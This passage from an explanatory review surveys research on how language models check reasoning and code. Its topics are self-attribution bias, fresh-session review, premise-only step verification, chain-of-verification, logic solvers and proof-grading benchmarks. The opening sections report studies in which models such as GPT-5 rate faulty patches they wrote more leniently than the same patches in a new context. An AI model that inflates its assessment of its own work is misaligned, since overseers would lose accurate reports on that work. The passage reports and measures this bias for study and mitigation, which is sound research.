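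The model rated the patch in one of three settings. In the same-turn setting, it wrote and rated the patch in a single response. In the previous-turn setting, the patch appeared as the model's earlier message, and a user then asked for a rating. In the new-context setting, the patch appeared in a user's message as a proposed solution, with no earlier conversation.

Khullar and colleagues summarized the ratings with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counted as half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in a new context, 0.92 after a previous turn and 0.89 in the same turn. Out of 100 pairs of one correct and one faulty patch, the model therefore ordered about one pair wrongly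 in the new context and about 11 in the same turn.

GPT-5 raised the scores of faulty patches more than those of correct ones, which is worse than raising every score equally. Adding one point to every patch would have left their order, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. A user can offset an equal increase by raising the pass mark, but no pass mark can restore the lost separation between faulty and correct patches.

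The effect also seems to depend on the model having actually written the patch. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches with an AUROC of 0.99 even when they appeared in its own turn. That comparison changes the rater as well as the authorship, but across many pairs of models, ratings rose most when the rater and the author were the same model. Developers often test a checker on stored examples from other sources, so they could measure an AUROC of 0.99 for a setup that achieves only 0.89 on the model's own work.

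This seems to conflict with Tsui and with Chen and colleagues, who found large effects for errors that the models had not made. The difference may come from the question the models were asked. A request to rate a patch already singles it out as something to judge, whoever wrote it. A wrong sum in the middle of a chain of reasoning doesn't stand out in this way, so a label that sets it apart makes a bigger difference.

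Telling a model who wrote a patch made little difference to its ratings. In a new context, Khullar and colleagues told models that they had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote it, and average scores usually stayed within half a point of each other. The models rated the security risk of insecure patches, so the results are only indirect evidence about how models judge correctness. The test also doesn't show that a user can undo the bias by telling a model, in the original conversation, that someone else wrote its work.

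Giving Claude Sonnet 4 a larger reasoning budget didn't consistently improve its security ratings either. This doesn't contradict the small blind spot that *Self-Correction Bench* found in reasoning models, because a model can be good at recovering from a mistake in the middle of a problem and still be biased when it judges finished work.

### How a model could tell that a text is its own

If a stated name has little effect but real authorship has a large one, the model must be responding to something in the text. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) describe a possible mechanism in *From Simulation to Enaction*. They measured entropy, which is low when a model is confident about the next word and high when it considers many words possible. Llama-3.1-70B read its own answers to 20 prompts and four other models' answers to the same prompts. Its entropy was lowest on its own answers, whether they appeared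 in its own turn, in the user's turn or without any chat format, and was lowest of all in its own turn.

Other large models showed the same pattern, but models with around 2 billion parameters and the version of Llama not yet trained as an assistant did not. So whether a model wrote a text and whether the text carries the model's role label each affect its behavior. If leniency depends on both, it should be greatest when a model judges its own work in its own turn, as it was for code. Asvin G. and Lindsey did not test error-checking, so this link to leniency is a conjecture.

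Self-attribution bias is easy to confuse with self-preference, a model's tendency to favor its own outputs over those of others. If a model compares two lease plans and prefers the one it wrote, it might favor its own style, or its plan might be better. In self-attribution bias, the same plan gets a higher mark in one setting than in another, so neither style nor quality can explain the difference. Grading the plan in a new conversation removes the setting that causes this bias, but doesn't remove the model's style from the text.

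Self-preference is also hard to measure, because style and quality vary together. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) used a corrected measure to recalculate it for five open models on mathematics problems. The estimate fell for all five, for example from 46.6% to 18.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 29.4% to 4.4% for Llama-3.3-70B.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided the problem by using a task with no right answer. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know whose selections they were scoring. But when the researchers added labels, judges gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own and lower scores to those labeled as another's, regardless of who had made them. Khullar and colleagues found almost no such effect of stated authorship. The tasks may explain the difference, since a judge can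 check a code patch more objectively than a matter of taste. In either case, leaving the author's name out of a review request has no downside.

### Earlier answers in the conversation

A same-session reviewer sees more than the text under review. The history may contain the model's earlier judgments too, including an assurance that the work is finished. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, shows that even a one-word judgment can influence a later one. Armstrong asked 22 open models a yes-or-no question, such as whether chess is a sport, and inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer. The model then answered a different question about the same subject, such as whether chess is mainly a hobby. The measure was the change in the model's preference for "Yes" on the later question:

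coupling = (log-odds of "Yes" after an inserted "Yes") − (log-odds of "Yes" after an inserted "No").

The two conversations differed in exactly one token, so any difference in the later answer came from that token. Across 3,600 pairs of questions, the inserted answer shifted the later one even though nobody had asked the model to be consistent. An earlier "Yes" could make a later "Yes" either more or less likely. Removing a single direction from each model's internal activity eliminated at least 83% of the effect. The answers were one-word opinions rather than reviews, but the results give a reason to be wary of asking for a second review in a conversation that already contains the first.

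### Reviewing whole documents

Song's *Cross-Context Review* comes closest to what users do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts in Korean, 10 each of program code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Five errors were then planted in each text, 150 in total. The same model reviewed each text in four ways, three times per way. A program matched the findings to the planted errors by location and keywords.

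| Review | History visible? | Original request visible? | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, text only | No | No | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| One same-session review | Yes | Yes | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | No | Yes | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Second same-session review | Yes, with the first review | Yes | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The first version of the paper reported that the fresh session with only the text beat all three alternatives, and that the ranking held in every run. While reusing the data for a later study, Song found that both statements were wrong. The fresh session came first only in the first run, where it scored 37.2% against 25.7% for a single same-session review. In the second run, the same-session review scored higher, 28.6% to 25.0%.

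Song could not confirm that the findings in the third same-session run were the model's unedited output, and therefore excluded the run. A program session had transcribed the reviews into structured files without keeping the model's raw output, and 92% of this run's descriptions of findings appear word for word in the script that wrote the files. The run's F1 was only 19.4%, so excluding it raised the average for a single same-session review from 24.5% to 27.1%.

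Without the run, the fresh session's advantage over a single same-session review is no longer significant. Its p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the two methods were equally good, rose from 0.043 to 0.26, and version 2 withdraws the claim. The advantage over a fresh session that also sees the request is no longer significant either, at p = 0.057. In several of the remaining runs, all 30 files share one timestamp, and Song calls these records "unverified rather than known to be clean".

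The data still support the claim that a fresh session beats a second review in the same session (p = 0.004). The second review made more false alarms and caught fewer planted errors than a fresh one, which fits the idea that the first review interferes with the second. But the two scored almost the same in the third run, and they also differed in language, with the same-session reviews in Korean and the fresh ones in English. English may help the model reason, but the answer key was in Korean, so the matching program may have missed some valid findings in the English reviews. Nobody knows whether the language difference helped or hurt the fresh reviews overall.

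These results show little sign of leniency. The single same-session review reported more problems per text than the fresh session, 5.6 against 4.5, and caught slightly more of the planted errors. A lenient reviewer should report fewer problems. The fresh session's small lead in F1 came from higher precision.

Comparing the two rows where the reviewer sees the request, but only one has the earlier conversation, comes closest to isolating the effect of history. The fresh session did worse, 23.8% to 27.1%, though Song didn't test this difference and the languages differ here as well. The fresh session may have shown no benefit partly because the errors were planted. If models are most lenient toward work they actually produced, as the code ratings suggest, planted errors will tend to hide that leniency.

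### What a new conversation removes

The history may also contain information a model needs. *What Else Needs Fixing?* (2026) tested models on updating a document produced through a conversation, where changing one element may require changes to others. GPT-5.4-mini scored 90.7% with only the final document, 92.7% with only the conversation and 93.0% with both. Qwen3.5-122B scored 81.7%, 86.7% and 90.3% in the same conditions. The conversation recorded why elements depended on one another, which the final document did not fully show.

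History also helps a model avoid repeating mistakes when it gets outside feedback. *A-ProS* (2026) had models solve programming problems, with an automatic judge reporting the result of each attempt. When GPT-5 and DeepSeek worked together, keeping the full conversation cut the share of retries that repeated the previous attempt's failure from 41.8% to 11.8%. Both tasks involve revising work rather than judging it, and in *A-ProS* the automatic judge supplied the verdict, so a lenient model could do little harm. The results suggest reviewing work in a new session but repairing it in the old one.

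There is a theoretical limit to what any new session can do if the same model does the checking. Brilliant (2026), in *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs*, considers a checker that passes a share q of wrong answers. Since it can pass at most all of the right ones,

P(pass | right) / P(pass | wrong) ≤ 1/q.

This ratio is the factor by which a pass should raise the odds that the answer is right. If the checker passes 99% of wrong answers, the factor is at most about 1.01, so a pass is almost no evidence that the answer is right. Repeating the check adds little if the checker fails for the same reasons each time. Brilliant argues that a fresh context removes errors caused by the conversation but not those caused by the model's training. The argument is mathematical and rests on stated assumptions rather than measurements, but it fits Tsui's finding that small models missed most of their natural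 errors under either label.

The best evidence that moving the text is enough to improve judgment is that AUROC rose from 0.92 to 0.99 when GPT-5's patches were moved from its previous turn to a new context. The text and the model stayed the same, and the wording of the request changed only slightly. But the history was a single short exchange, and a patch either passes its tests or fails. Nobody has yet shown that removing the history finds more errors than asking once in the same session when the text is a long document produced over a full working conversation. Such a conversation can also run to more than 50,000 tokens, ten times the length of the text under review, so any gain could come from shortening the input rather than from removing the model's earlier commitments.

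Starting a new session takes little effort, so it is still a sensible default, especially for a second review. In the lease example, the reviewer needs both the lease and the plan, but not the model's earlier drafts or its claim that 25 May leaves six days to spare.

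## Checking each reasoning step against only its premises

A new conversation removes the history, but the reviewer still has to judge the whole text at once. Checking steps in isolation also limits the text in each call to one step and its premises. The method comes from *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023). They found that GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, approved nearly every solution when given the whole solution at once. They suspected that most of the text was irrelevant to any given step and distracted the model.

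### The procedure on the lease plan

Mukherjee and colleagues use a version that works on ordinary text:

1. Split the answer into numbered steps.
2. For each step, ask a model which earlier steps it directly relies on.
3. Judge each step with two calls. One looks for calculation errors in the step alone, and the other looks for logical errors in the step given its premises. The step fails if either call finds an error.
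4. Go through the steps in order. If a step passed but one of its premises is faulty, mark the step as an inherited error.

The last stage needs no judgment, so an ordinary program can do it. When a step has an inherited error, the program marks every step that relies on it, directly or indirectly, as having an inherited error too.

The answer can be represented as a graph, with an arrow from each premise to the step that uses it. In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), an arrow from step i to step j means that answering j requires the answer to i. The arrows never form a loop, so the steps can always be ordered so that each comes after its premises. *Graph of Verification* (2025) checks the steps in such an order and accepts the whole answer only if every step passes.

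On the lease plan, correct verdicts would give this result:

| Step | Premises | Verdict on the step | After tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The lease is to end on 30 June | Tenant's request | Pass | Sound |
| 2. The lease requires 60 days' notice | Lease clause | Pass | Sound |
| 3. The last day for notice is 31 May | 1, 2 | Fail | Error within the step |
| 4. Write a letter giving notice for 30 June | 1 | Pass | Sound |
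| 5. Send it on 25 May, six days early | 3, 4 | Pass | Inherited error |
| 6. Return the keys on 30 June | 1 | Pass | Sound |

Suppose the model now corrects step 3 to 1 May. Step 5 needs a new check because its premise has changed, and this time the step itself fails, since 25 May is 24 days after the deadline. Steps 4 and 6 don't depend on step 3, so their verdicts stand. A program with a record of which steps depend on which can therefore recheck only the steps that a correction affects.

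An inherited error is a step that depends on an earlier error, but its conclusion may still be true. If step 5 had told the tenant to post the letter on 20 April, tracing would still mark it as an inherited error, even though 20 April meets the real deadline. The result also depends on which links between steps the model lists. Step 6 arguably relies on step 5, because returning the keys on 30 June only makes sense if the notice was valid. If the model listed that link, step 6 would be an inherited error too.

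If every step must pass, one false alarm is enough to reject a sound answer, and longer answers give the checker more chances to raise one. If a checker passes a sound step with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it passes a sound answer of n steps with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.98, this is 89% for six steps and 55% for thirty.

### Where one step ends and the next begins

The lease plan is already numbered, but many answers are not, and programs often split those into steps at blank lines. In *STEPWISER*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) show how this can separate a phrase such as "for the second term, we have" from the equation it introduces. A checker can do little with either piece, because the phrase makes no claim and the equation no longer has the context that explains its purpose.

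Under their rules, a step should serve one purpose, follow an unbroken line of reasoning, and end where the work enters a new phase, such as moving from solving for a variable to verifying the answer. They had a large model divide correct solutions by these rules, discarded any division that altered the text, and trained smaller models on the rest to mark step boundaries as they write. The trained 7-billion-parameter model averaged 6.8 steps per solution, compared with 9.9 when a program split the original model's solutions at blank lines. Its accuracy on a mathematics test stayed at 73.3%.

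The new boundaries helped some judges and not others. Xiong and colleagues trained a small judge by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct verdicts, and the new boundaries raised its average score on ProcessBench from 32.4 to 36.1. A judge trained only to reproduce the labels scored 27.5 with the old boundaries and 27.2 with the new ones. Both judges saw the problem and all the earlier steps, so they could recover from a badly placed boundary by rereading those steps. A checker that sees only the premises can't do this, so badly placed boundaries probably hurt it more.

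Step boundaries are harder to find in a reasoning model's chain of thought. Splitting it at blank lines often produces more than 150 pieces of about 30 tokens each. *LCoT-GV* (2026) instead splits at words such as "So", "Actually" and "Wait", which usually signal a change of direction. Another option is to require the model to write its steps in a fixed form. In *SAFE*, by Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026), each step must state a single relation between two things, such as a film and its director.

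Steps can also be too large. Step 5 of the lease plan contains both a posting date and the claim that this date leaves six days to spare. If the checker returns only "no", the tenant can't tell which part is wrong. Smaller steps solve this but require more calls and create more links for the model to get right.

### How much of the answer each call sees

A step check can show the model anything from a single sentence to the full answer. For step 5 of the lease plan, the options are:

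| Context | Example | What the call contains |
|---|---|---|
| Step alone | Calculation check in Mukherjee and colleagues | Step 5 |
| Step and premises | Logic check in Mukherjee and colleagues | Steps 3, 4 and 5 |
| All earlier steps | Judge in Xiong and colleagues | The tenant's request and steps 1 to 5 |
| Whole answer | *Right Is Not Enough* | The tenant's request and all six steps |

A checker that sees only the step can catch an arithmetic error like 5 × 16 = 96, but it doesn't have the deadline that the posting date has to meet. Adding the premises gives it a deadline, but the wrong one. A checker that sees all the earlier steps has the facts to work out that the real deadline is 1 May and to reject step 5 directly, without tracing. Leaving out the wider context therefore improves checking only if that context distracts the checker more than it helps.

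*Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested checking steps one at a time without narrowing the context. Each call asked for a judgment of one step but included the entire solution, even the later steps. The test set had solutions to 204 competition problems, and mathematics graduate students had judged whether the reasoning in each solution was sound. Some checkers also received a list of typical errors, such as circular reasoning or guessing a general rule from a few cases. The table shows F1 for identifying faulty solutions.

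| Checker | Whole solution | Step by step | Whole solution, with error list | Step by step, with error list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 52.9 | 57.6 | 66.7 | 74.3 |
| o1-mini | 60.8 | 68.6 | 65.2 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.8 | 71.6 | 77.1 | 82.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.9 | 73.7 | 82.8 | 83.4 |

Splitting helped in seven of the eight comparisons, so some of the benefit of step checks doesn't depend on hiding context from the checker. But for three of the four models, adding the error list to a whole-solution review helped more than splitting did. The list needs no extra calls, while full step checking with Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.97 for the set, compared with $0.37 for the plain review.

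Guo and colleagues report larger gains on solutions with more than nine steps, where QwQ-32B rose from 66.7 to 85.7 when both conditions included the error list. There were very few of these solutions, and scores such as 2/3, 6/7 and 8/9 could come from as few as four faulty ones.

Splitting an answer into steps may not help if the model can't judge each step. Kwon and colleagues gave models questions that required combining facts from several passages, and had each model check every step as it went and revise any it marked as wrong. Average accuracy fell from 76.7% without checking to 75.2%. A separate verifier trained for the task raised accuracy by 8.8 points over the strongest baseline. It had learned from 11,500 examples of sound and faulty steps, so its advantage may come from that training as well as from being a different model.

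### Removing irrelevant premises

Ling and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write its solutions in a format they call Natural Program. The model first lists and numbers the facts in the question. It then starts each step by citing the numbers of the facts and earlier steps it uses, as in "#4 (by #2)". A program copies these cited premises into the prompt for checking that step.

For each of six tasks, including school mathematics and questions about dates, people selected 50 sound solutions and 50 faulty ones. The table shows the average results. "All premises" means the model call that checked a step included every fact in the question and every earlier step.

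| What GPT-3.5 judged | Worked examples in the prompt | Sound solutions passed | Faulty solutions caught | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole solution | 2 | 97% | 7% | 52% |
| Each step, all premises | 1 | 66% | 48% | 57% |
| Each step, minimal premises | 1 | 85% | 54% | 69% |
| Each step, minimal premises | 0 | 75% | 31% | 53% |

The checker caught 54% of faulty solutions when it checked each step separately, compared with 7% when it judged solutions whole. Other differences may explain part of this rise, because the solutions judged whole were in ordinary prose, the others were in the numbered format, and the prompts differed too. Checking steps separately also led the checker to reject 15% of sound solutions instead of 3%.

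The checks in the second and third rows both go step by step with one worked example, so comparing them isolates the effect of irrelevant premises. Removing those premises raised the share of faulty solutions caught by only six points but the share of sound solutions passed by 19, so the main benefit in this experiment was fewer false alarms. More than half of the 19-point gain came from the date questions, where that share rose from 26% to 90%.

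Removing the worked example lowered average accuracy by 16 points to 53%, close to chance. This was a larger change than the 12 points gained by narrowing the premises. These rates shouldn't be applied to current models, which are far more capable than GPT-3.5 and may not need an example to understand the task. But they show how easily the effect of a prompt change can be mistaken for an effect of the method.

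Judging the reasoning more accurately did not lead to better final answers. Ling and colleagues generated ten solutions per problem, discarded any with a rejected step, and took the most common answer among the rest. Accuracy was slightly lower than with a vote over all ten. One reason is that some of the discarded solutions had faulty reasoning but the right answer. In one problem, 0.81 inches of rain fell in March and 0.35 inches less in April. The model correctly calculated 0.46 inches for April but cited only the second fact, so the checker rejected the step. Ling and colleagues count this as catching an error, but for a reader who only wants the April rainfall, it is a false alarm.

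### Finding the premises afterwards

Most answers don't come with numbered premises, so Mukherjee and colleagues tried two ways of having a model identify them after the solution was complete. In the first, the model receives the solution so far and lists all the premises of the next step at once. In the second, it classifies each earlier step separately as a premise or not. The second method takes n(n − 1)/2 calls for n steps, or 190 for 20 steps, and was also less accurate. On school mathematics solutions with correct answers, GPT-4o reached an F1 of 91.5 with the first method and 85.6 with the second. When judging pairs of steps, models tended to include indirect links. In the lease plan, that would mean listing step 2 as a premise of step 5 even though step 5 depends on it only through step 3.

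Recall matters more than precision in identifying a step's premises, because a missing premise does more harm than an extra one. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama 3.1 70B found 97% of the premises and GPT-4o found 90%, but Qwen 2.5 7B found only 60%. Later prompts for this task require more justification. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), GPT-5 has to explain why each premise is necessary, and *DAG-Math* (2025) requires the reason before the list of premises.

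Mukherjee and colleagues then compared checking each step against all the earlier steps with checking it against only the premises the model had identified. The figures are the percentage of steps that each model correctly classified as sound, faulty in themselves, or inherited errors. Each cell gives the result for all earlier steps first, then for premises only.

| Model | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Competition problems (MATH) | MATH solutions with right answers |
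|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6 → 64.5 | 60.2 → 54.9 | 90.6 → 51.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.4 → 81.9 | 69.8 → 75.5 | 96.2 → 77.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.9 → 69.7 | 56.3 → 66.0 | 98.1 → 82.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 63.6 → 79.4 | 65.1 → 75.6 | 98.0 → 88.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 63.1 → 80.6 | 67.5 → 77.3 | 99.8 → 90.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7 → 72.3 | 63.0 → 69.5 | 93.4 → 71.9 |
| GPT-4o | 68.5 → 79.8 | 66.5 → 76.5 | 98.6 → 91.8 |

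The premise check did better in 13 of the 14 overall comparisons. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, which fell by more than five points because it started rejecting about half of the steps in solutions with right answers. Every model lost accuracy on those solutions, and the larger ones generally lost less.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the answers are wrong. On MATH solutions with wrong answers, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 50.9% to 70.1%, a gain of 19.2 points, while on those with right answers it lost 6.7. If a share p of the solutions are right, and leaving aside the artificial errors described below, the net change is

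19.2(1 − p) − 6.7p,

which is positive as long as p is below about 74%. For Llama 3.1 70B, the same calculation gives a break-even of about 46%. The overall figures in the table come mostly from faulty solutions, so they would overstate the benefit for a model that is usually right. A user may still accept more false alarms if a missed error would be expensive.

The extra false alarms seem to conflict with Ling and colleagues' finding that narrower context reduced them. A likely reason is that the premise check in Mukherjee and colleagues' experiment makes two separate calls and fails a step if either finds an error, while the baseline makes only one. A second call should raise both the number of errors caught and the number of false alarms, whatever the context. Because this experiment tests the whole procedure, Ling and colleagues' second and third rows are better evidence about the effect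 of context alone.

The largest gain was on inherited errors. In school mathematics solutions with wrong answers, GPT-4o correctly classified 13.2% of these errors when it saw all the earlier steps and 44.9% with premises and tracing. Llama 3.1 70B went from 12.0% to 57.5%. Accuracy on errors within a step rose less, from 48.2% to 55.1% for GPT-4o and from 60.9% to 75.3% for Llama. Much of the gain on inherited errors comes from tracing, which finds them automatically once the earlier error and the link are known, whereas in the baseline the model had to recognize them by itself.

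Another model, OpenAI's o1-preview, produced the answer key by labeling the premises and errors. Two of the researchers checked about a tenth of its work and disagreed with 4 of 71 sets of premise labels and 5 of 71 sets of error labels. The labels are accurate enough to support a gain of ten points, but a difference of one or two points means little. If o1-preview missed an error, the answer key would count that step as sound, and a checker that caught the error would be marked wrong.

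Some of the faulty solutions contained errors that GPT-4o had inserted on purpose, with the later steps adjusted to match. These errors were easier to catch. When shown only each step's premises, GPT-4o classified 86.7% of steps correctly in school mathematics solutions with inserted errors, and 65.2% in those where the writer had made the errors unintentionally.

### Answering questions without the draft

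In the checks so far, the model sees a claim and judges whether it is right. A checker can instead be given only the question that the claim answers, and a program or another model call can then compare the checker's answer with the claim. For step 3 of the lease plan, the question would be "What date is 60 days before 30 June?", with no mention of 31 May.

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to checking facts. Llama 65B drafted an answer, wrote questions to test its facts, answered them, and then rewrote the draft. The experiments varied what the model could see while answering the questions. The first two columns below show the percentage of list entries that were correct, first for questions such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?" and then for harder ones based on Wikipedia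 categories. The third shows the percentage of facts in a biography that an automatic fact-checker supported.

| How the model answered the checking questions | Birthplace lists | Category lists | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 17 | 12 | 55.9 |
| With the draft in view | 29 | 15 | 60.8 |
| Draft hidden, all questions together | 36 | 21 | – |
| Draft hidden, each question separately | 32 | 22 | 63.7 |
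| As above, plus an explicit comparison with the draft | – | – | 71.4 |

Hiding the draft helped on every task, which fits Dhuliawala and colleagues' explanation that a model tends to repeat a mistake in its context. Separating the questions from each other made little further difference. The gap between 36 and 32 may be chance, since there were only 56 birthplace questions and 55 category questions. On biographies, the largest single improvement came from a separate call that compared each answer with the draft. Without that call, a model may answer a question correctly but fail to detect that the draft contradicts the answer.

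Some of the gain in precision came from deleting entries. On the birthplace lists, the best method reduced the average number of wrong entries from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also reduced the average number of correct ones from 0.59 to 0.38.

The paper also reports that only about 17% of the entries in the original birthplace lists were correct, while the model answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly. Asking the questions separately explains only part of this difference, because recalling where a given politician was born is also easier than thinking of politicians born in a given city. That is also why the method can work, since checking an entry requires only the easier task.

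When the draft was hidden, open questions led to a precision of 22% on the category lists, compared with 19% for yes-or-no questions. In a few examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with a stated fact whether or not it was true. The difference in precision is small, but it is relevant to premise-only checks because these usually show the checker a claim and ask for a "yes" or "no". Where a step has a definite result, such as a date or a sum, a checker can recalculate it from the premises instead. This is less practical for a step such as "the clause is therefore unenforceable", where the reasoning matters as much as the conclusion.

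Dhuliawala and colleagues gave the model no documents, so it could rely only on what it had learned in training. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that the method can confirm a wrong answer in a specialized field if the model's knowledge is wrong or out of date. The lease check avoids this problem in step 2 because the clause is one of the premises.

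### Passing steps to a logic solver

Once a program has isolated a step and its premises, a logic solver can give the final verdict instead of a language model. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) passes each step to such a solver, a program that determines whether one set of formulas follows from another. The model writes the step in three parts: the premises it uses, any unstated background knowledge, such as "a father is a parent", and the conclusion. A language model then translates these into SMT-LIB, a formal language that solvers can read.

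The solver adds the opposite of the conclusion to the premises and looks for a contradiction. If there is one, the conclusion must follow. For step 3 of the lease plan, number the days of an ordinary year from 1 January, so that 30 June is day 181 and 31 May is day 151. The premises and background are

end = 181, notice = 60, deadline = end − notice,

and the step claims that deadline = 151. The solver adds deadline ≠ 151 and finds no contradiction, because deadline = 121, which is 1 May, satisfies everything. The claim therefore doesn't follow. A second test shows that the premises actually rule it out.

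The method also checks that the premises come from the question, that the background knowledge is acceptable, and that the premises don't contradict one another. Contradictory premises logically imply every conclusion, so the solver would accept any step based on them. Hu and colleagues combine these checks with the solver's result into a score for each step. If the score is too low, the model receives a short account of what failed and rewrites the step before continuing. Errors are therefore less likely to spread than when checking starts after the answer is finished.

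On SARA, a set of questions about applying US tax law, the method raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 60.3% to 73.2% and reduced the share of steps that the solver could not verify from 32.6% to 10.8%. With only the premise checks and no solver, accuracy still rose by 10.7 points, so most of the improvement in final answers did not require formal logic. It may have come from giving the model another chance to write steps whose premises were poorly grounded. The solver mainly increased the share of verified steps, but this measure favors the method because the model keeps rewriting steps until the solver verifies them.

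Failing the solver's test is weak evidence that a step is wrong. On SemEval, another set of reasoning questions, Gemini 2.5 gave the right answer 93.7% of the time, yet the solver could not verify 63.8% of its steps. With LogicTrack, accuracy stayed the same and the unverified share rose to 74.0%. On SARA, Gemini's unverified share rose from 55.0% to 68.4% and accuracy fell slightly. A step can fail because the translation is faulty, because it leaves out something obvious, or because the solver can't decide the formula. Passing isn't conclusive either, because the solver proves only that one formula follows from others, and a language model decided that those formulas mean the same as the original sentences.

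### Where the method fails

A missing premise can make a sound step look unsupported, but it can also hide an error. Suppose the model omits step 3 from the premises of step 5. The checker may pass step 5 because none of the listed premises contradicts 25 May, and the missing link prevents tracing step 5 back to the wrong deadline.

For strong models on short mathematics problems, missing premises don't seem to be the main problem. When Mukherjee and colleagues supplied the premises from the answer key, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o were about as accurate as they were with premises they had found themselves, though GPT-4o gained 3.5 points on one of the four datasets. Legal and practical reasoning may be harder because a step can rely on facts that nobody wrote down. Ling and colleagues allow for this by letting the checker use common knowledge, such as November having 30 days. Leaving out a rule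 of contract law that applies only in some countries is riskier.

Premise-only checking also loses its advantage when a step depends on everything before it. One of Ling and colleagues' tasks was to join the last letters of a series of words. Each step relied on all the earlier ones, so the minimal premises were the full premises. The checker caught only 6% of faulty solutions, the same as when it judged them whole. Without the worked example it caught 80%, but it also rejected 88% of the sound ones, so it had only become more likely to reject any solution. Long answers often end with this kind of step. If the lease plan ended with "these steps therefore end the lease validly", checking that claim would mean checking the whole plan against the whole lease.

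The third weakness is that the checker can miss a misread question. Ling and colleagues describe a problem in which Melanie has 10 quarters and 17 pennies, and her parents give her more pennies. The question is how many penny coins she has now. GPT-3.5 read "pennies" as a unit of money and converted the quarters, which gave a starting total of 267. The step cited only the fact about Melanie's original coins, and it follows from that fact if one accepts the reading. The later steps used the same reading, and the checker did not detect the mistake. Narrowing the context may have made the mistake harder to notice, because it left out the pennies from her parents, which make the intended meaning clearer.

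The same mistake could occur in step 1 of the lease plan. If the tenant had written that they wanted to leave at the end of July, every later calculation could be correct and the notice would still be for the wrong date. The call for step 1 can catch this only if it includes the tenant's own words. If the program treats the model's summary of the request as a given fact, no call will compare the summary with the request.

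## Checking long proofs part by part

Most experiments with premise-only checking used short solutions to problems with a single right answer. Proofs are a better test because they are long and one false step can leave the conclusion unsupported. They also often have no final number to compare with an answer key, so a checker has to follow the argument. Experts can mark each step as right or wrong, which shows whether a checker flagged the steps that are wrong.

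### Grading every step in one call

Hard2Verify, the benchmark by Pandit and colleagues, contains 200 solutions to 80 problems from recent competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions. A team of 52 annotators, most of them with graduate degrees, marked 780 of the 1,860 steps as incorrect. Grading one solution took 90 minutes on average, and reviewing the grades took another 63. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct in every step.

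In the main test, a checker read the whole solution in one call and judged every step. In a second test, it had to name the first incorrect step. The table gives percentages for six of the 29 checkers. A solution counts as flagged if the checker rejected any of its steps.

| Checker | Sound steps passed | Faulty steps caught | Faulty solutions flagged | First error located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
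| GPT-5 | 94.4 | 78.7 | 93.7 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2 | 78.6 | 90.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5 | 61.7 | 79.7 | 49.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5 | 43.7 | 58.9 | 25.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2 | 14.1 | 20.3 | 12.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.4 | 10.1 | 16.5 | 1.3 |

The weaker checkers fail because they approve nearly everything. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equation holds at a single point and then treated it as true everywhere. The annotators caught the error, but the open model Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step. GPT-5 is far better, though it too is much more reliable at noticing that a solution has an error than at finding where the first one occurs. It is therefore more useful for deciding whether to trust a proof than for repairing one.

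Changing the prompt can improve whole-proof grading without splitting the proof. Pandit and colleagues compared asking for the first error directly with asking for a verdict on every step and taking the first "no". The second method raised GPT-5's balanced F1 for locating the error from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8, perhaps because it makes the model examine each step more closely. However, it lowered Seed-OSS-36B's from 45.2 to 33.6. Longer reasoning also helped, raising gpt-oss-120B's balanced F1 on the main test from 61.5 at its low reasoning setting to 74.6 at its high one. A part-by-part method therefore has to beat a whole-proof grader with a good prompt and a high reasoning setting.

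Pandit and colleagues also take it as a sign that checking is easier than solving that the three writers generally judged a larger share of their own steps correctly than they had written correctly. The comparison sets a low standard, because a checker that approves every step is right about exactly the steps the writer got right, so it would tie without catching any errors.

### Rewriting a proof as modules

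In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a model rewrite a proof so that each piece can stand alone, then check the pieces separately. They borrow the idea from Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A Lean proof states exactly what each lemma assumes and concludes. The rewritten proof does the same in ordinary mathematical prose, and a language model checks it instead of Lean's checking program.

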